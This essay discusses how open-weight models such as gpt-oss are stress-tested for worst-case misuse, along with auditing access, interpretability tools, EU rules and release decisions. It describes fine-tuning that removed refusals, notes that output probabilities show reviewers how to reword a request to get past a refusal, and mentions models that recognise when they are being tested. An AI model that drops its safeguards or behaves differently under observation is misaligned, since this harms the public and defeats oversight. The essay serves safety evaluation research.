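In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Developers of open models had often estimated harm by measuring how often the released version refused dangerous requests. This method doesn't account for someone changing the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to build the version a capable attacker would want.

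They imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They then trained a near-final copy of the larger model further, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software.

One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and general ability stayed about the same. For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web and to find errors in laboratory procedures, its weakest skill relative to experts. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

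They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below the High risk level, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines their results with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test of the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models | Compared with experts |
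|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 | Below their 80% |
| Errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek | Below their 54% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better | Below their 36.4% |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference | Above their 20% |
| Professional hacking puzzles | 3 points worse | Not tested | No expert score |
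| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not tested | No expert score |

The outside group SecureBio also ran four biology tests. On average the fine-tuned model matched o3 and beat DeepSeek by about three to five points.

Hacking improved little with training. The original model never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed through general weaknesses such as giving up too soon. An attacker can keep trying, however. Wallace and colleagues therefore estimated the share of puzzles the model would solve in *k* attempts with the formula

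share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. If attempts were independent, *α* would be 1. A lower value allows for a model that repeats its mistakes. With *p* at 5%, for example, 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but with *α* at 0.5 the chance is only 40%. By their estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably alert the defenders of a live system.

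OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High capability level in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, and OpenAI cited the results as one reason for publishing the model.

This is much better evidence than OpenAI offered for CLIP. The comparison was also cautious in one respect, because the team didn't fine-tune the rival open models for harm and so probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

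OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while it was making the comparison. OpenAI found the new models strong enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. Their release made gpt-oss's added risk look smaller, although gpt-oss itself was no safer. If every developer reasons this way, open models can become very dangerous through a series of releases that each add little risk. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

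They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, was glad that OpenAI had stopped at 120 billion parameters, because he thought smaller open models carried less risk of misuse. In October 2026, Meta published an open model with 816 billion parameters. The gpt-oss results can't show how dangerous that model could become after similar training.

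### What the outside reviewers could not see

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its methods before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR (2025) explained that it examined only the plan for the fine-tuning experiments, not the merits of publishing the weights. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. It didn't change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to a confidential draft.

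METR's main unresolved complaint was about the High level itself. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI first replied that it made the decision holistically. It later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them.

This matters because the rating may have depended on very few results. METR noted that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except the one on errors in published procedures. If a model had to pass all four, a small gain on that test could have changed its rating, but outsiders can't tell whether this was the case without knowing the thresholds.

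### Pictures, sound and video

gpt-oss accepts and produces only text, and the tests reflected this. One standard virology test includes photographs from laboratories, so Wallace and colleagues used 101 questions that didn't need them. OpenAI noted that being text-only limited the model's usefulness for laboratory work that depends on seeing things.

A text-only model may not stay text-only, because people with the weights can attach an image encoder and train the two together. LLaVA combines CLIP with a language model in this way. A worst-case test of a text-only model should therefore include at least one attempt to add image input.

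For a model that already accepts images, testers would need to find out whether fine-tuning makes it good at reading laboratory photographs, and whether it can name strangers or work out where someone took a picture. They would also have to remove its refusals for both typed requests and requests written inside images.

Models that produce images need a different test, because an exam with right answers can't measure how convincing a fake photograph is or how easily someone could use it for harassment. Testers could fine-tune the model on pictures of a consenting volunteer and measure how many pictures, how much computing and how much skill it takes to produce a convincing likeness. They would then repeat this with existing open generators for comparison. They should also try to restore anything the developer removed, since outside researchers restored Chameleon's image output.

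The equivalent test for audio measures how many seconds of someone's speech a model needs to imitate their voice well enough to fool their relatives or a bank's voice check. Video combines these problems and adds the ability to track a person across cameras. OpenAI's text-only tests don't indicate how large any of these risks would be.

### Who the attacker is

OpenAI described its imagined attacker fairly clearly, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers often leave such assumptions vague. Zhang proposes that, before testing, they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. He compares this to the plans that medical researchers register before a trial, which make it harder to choose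 a convenient question afterwards.

Zhang's approach reveals an apparent mismatch in the gpt-oss tests. OpenAI's High level for biology concerns help for novices, but the tests assumed an attacker with advanced technical skills and a large budget. These are consistent only if a skilled person alters the model and a novice then uses it. This has happened with Stable Diffusion, where some people fine-tuned versions to depict particular individuals and others downloaded those versions millions of times.

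METR pointed out a related omission. A biology company with more money than the attacker OpenAI had assumed might retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the retrained model, which other people could then misuse. OpenAI had not asked METR to consider that case.

Zhang also cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that is right, withholding a model's weights may delay public access to its abilities by only about that long, though defenders could use the time. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's parliament in February 2026 that a test can show that a system is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Better profiles of attackers can't remove this basic weakness. Casper's *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also from 2026, treats managing these risks as unfinished research.

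### What reviewers can learn at each level of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers often need to look inside a model. Black-box access lets reviewers send inputs and see outputs, and white-box access adds the weights and internal activity. Developers can also offer levels of access between these two.

| Access | What reviewers can do | What remains hidden |
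|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Measure errors, compare groups of people, try jailbreaks | Why the model fails |
| Limited internal access | See the probabilities of different answers or some activations, and run approved experiments | Whatever the developer's interface leaves out |
| Full weights | Examine or change any part, fine-tune freely, repeat experiments years later | The training data, and how people use the model |

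Even limited access, such as seeing a model's output probabilities, can make a large difference to a reviewer. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request. If the reviewer can see that the probability of refusing was 51%, they know that a slight rewording might change the answer, whereas at 99% they would look for weaknesses elsewhere.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. Such access poses less risk to the developer than handing over weights, works for any model design, and lets reviewers try new inputs easily. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because the minimum is not enough for every audit.

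However, its claim that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice now looks too strong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Spark have since recognised when they were being tested, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that this can improve a model's behaviour. Solaiman and colleagues raise the simpler problem that a hosted interface may hide filters, so reviewers may unknowingly test the filters as well as the model.

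Full weights avoid that problem, but altering a large model can take even more hardware than running it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. That would require about 41 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $1 million.

Developers could allow deeper review without publishing weights, by letting reviewers work on their premises or by running experiments for them through a restricted interface. Anthropic could, for example, let an outside team choose which features to suppress in Claude during a test for misconduct, without giving anyone a copy of the model. This would answer much of the objection that Anthropic selects and interprets its own experiments.

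### Publishing the tools as well

Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train for a large model, so a small research group may not be able to study the model even with its weights. Google addressed this in December 2025 with Gemma Scope 2, a collection of ready-made interpretability tools for its open-weight Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

The collection includes transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activity at one point in the network, while a transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Both use only a few features at a time. Researchers can link transcoder features across layers to try to trace how one idea leads to another as the model produces an answer.

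All but the two smallest Gemma 3 models accept images, so outsiders can test whether a feature that responds to written instructions also responds to the same instructions in a screenshot. Anthropic's published audits don't include this kind of check. Outsiders can also suppress the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

When tools are free, outsiders can also find out how well they work. *AxBench* (2025) found that simpler methods were better than the first Gemma Scope, made for Gemma 2, at detecting concepts and steering the model. A developer that kept its model and tools private could have overestimated the tools for longer. The result covers only text and the earlier tools, so it doesn't establish how well Gemma Scope 2 handles pictures.

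### Choosing the reviewers

A developer that grants early access usually chooses who gets it. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed a review board to develop shared norms and coordinate researchers' access to models, data and code. They distinguished such access from testing a product on users, which is closer to what OpenAI did with most of DALL·E 2's early group.

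A board could make it harder for a developer to favour friendly researchers. It could also notice when nobody had asked to study an important risk. But the proposed board would encourage coordination and have no power over a company's weights, so a developer could reject its advice. It also couldn't recommend research on a model it didn't know about.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. In an earlier essay, Amodei had argued that existing measures were not enough, and cited Mythos Preview as evidence that AI models had become tools of global strategic consequence.

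It is too early to judge the pledges by what the evaluators find, but METR's earlier work shows which terms will matter. When METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, it planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the data it received was too limited, and OpenAI invited it back twice. OpenAI cooperated, but the outcome depended on its willingness to extend the visit. For gpt-oss, METR also needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. Evaluators who can stay for months will be much more useful if they can choose what to examine and publish criticism without permission.

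In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices, a broader task than testing a model. Such an auditor could check whether OpenAI set its private thresholds before the gpt-oss tests and whether it followed them.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation. It exempts developers of open-source models from some of these requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

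Developers of such models must test them, including with adversarial methods, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public, and the Act doesn't forbid publishing them. But some duties are harder to fulfil after publication, because a developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers.

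By a rough calculation, gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the threshold. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations even if they ran at their full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The threshold measures training compute, so a model below it could still be dangerous after someone fine-tunes it.

### Who should decide?

If a model stays closed, its developer alone decides what it may do and who may study it. Kapoor and colleagues object to this concentration of power. They argue that open weights let people adapt models to local needs, use them without sending private data to a company, and repeat earlier experiments. Open weights also help smaller companies compete, although only a few can afford to train a leading model. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, said that outside scrutiny makes developers hold themselves to a higher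 standard, according to Stanford's HAI research institute.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect open models to reduce the danger of everyone depending on the same system. CLIP is a partial counterexample. Because its weights were free and worked well, many developers built the same encoder into their chat models, which may have inherited its weaknesses.

On the other side, the people harmed by an open model have no say in its release. A developer can't take back weights it has published, though it can wait and publish them later. Zhang adds that wider access may help attackers more than defenders, at least for a while, because attackers need only one method that works, while defenders have to guard against all of them.

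While a developer delays a release, researchers lose time, customers have fewer choices, and another developer may publish something similar anyway. The case for delay is therefore strongest when no comparable open model exists and the possible harm is severe. It is much weaker for models like the larger versions of CLIP, which recognized faces only slightly better than a model that was already public.

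A growing number of major laboratories publish some models and keep others closed (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), which makes the reasons for each decision more important. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend that developers record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did, and publish much of this record. They would let developers share sensitive details, such as security flaws, with auditors instead of the public.

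That would be a modest requirement for a company that already runs extensive tests. Under it, OpenAI would have had to tell outsiders why it released the larger CLIP models.
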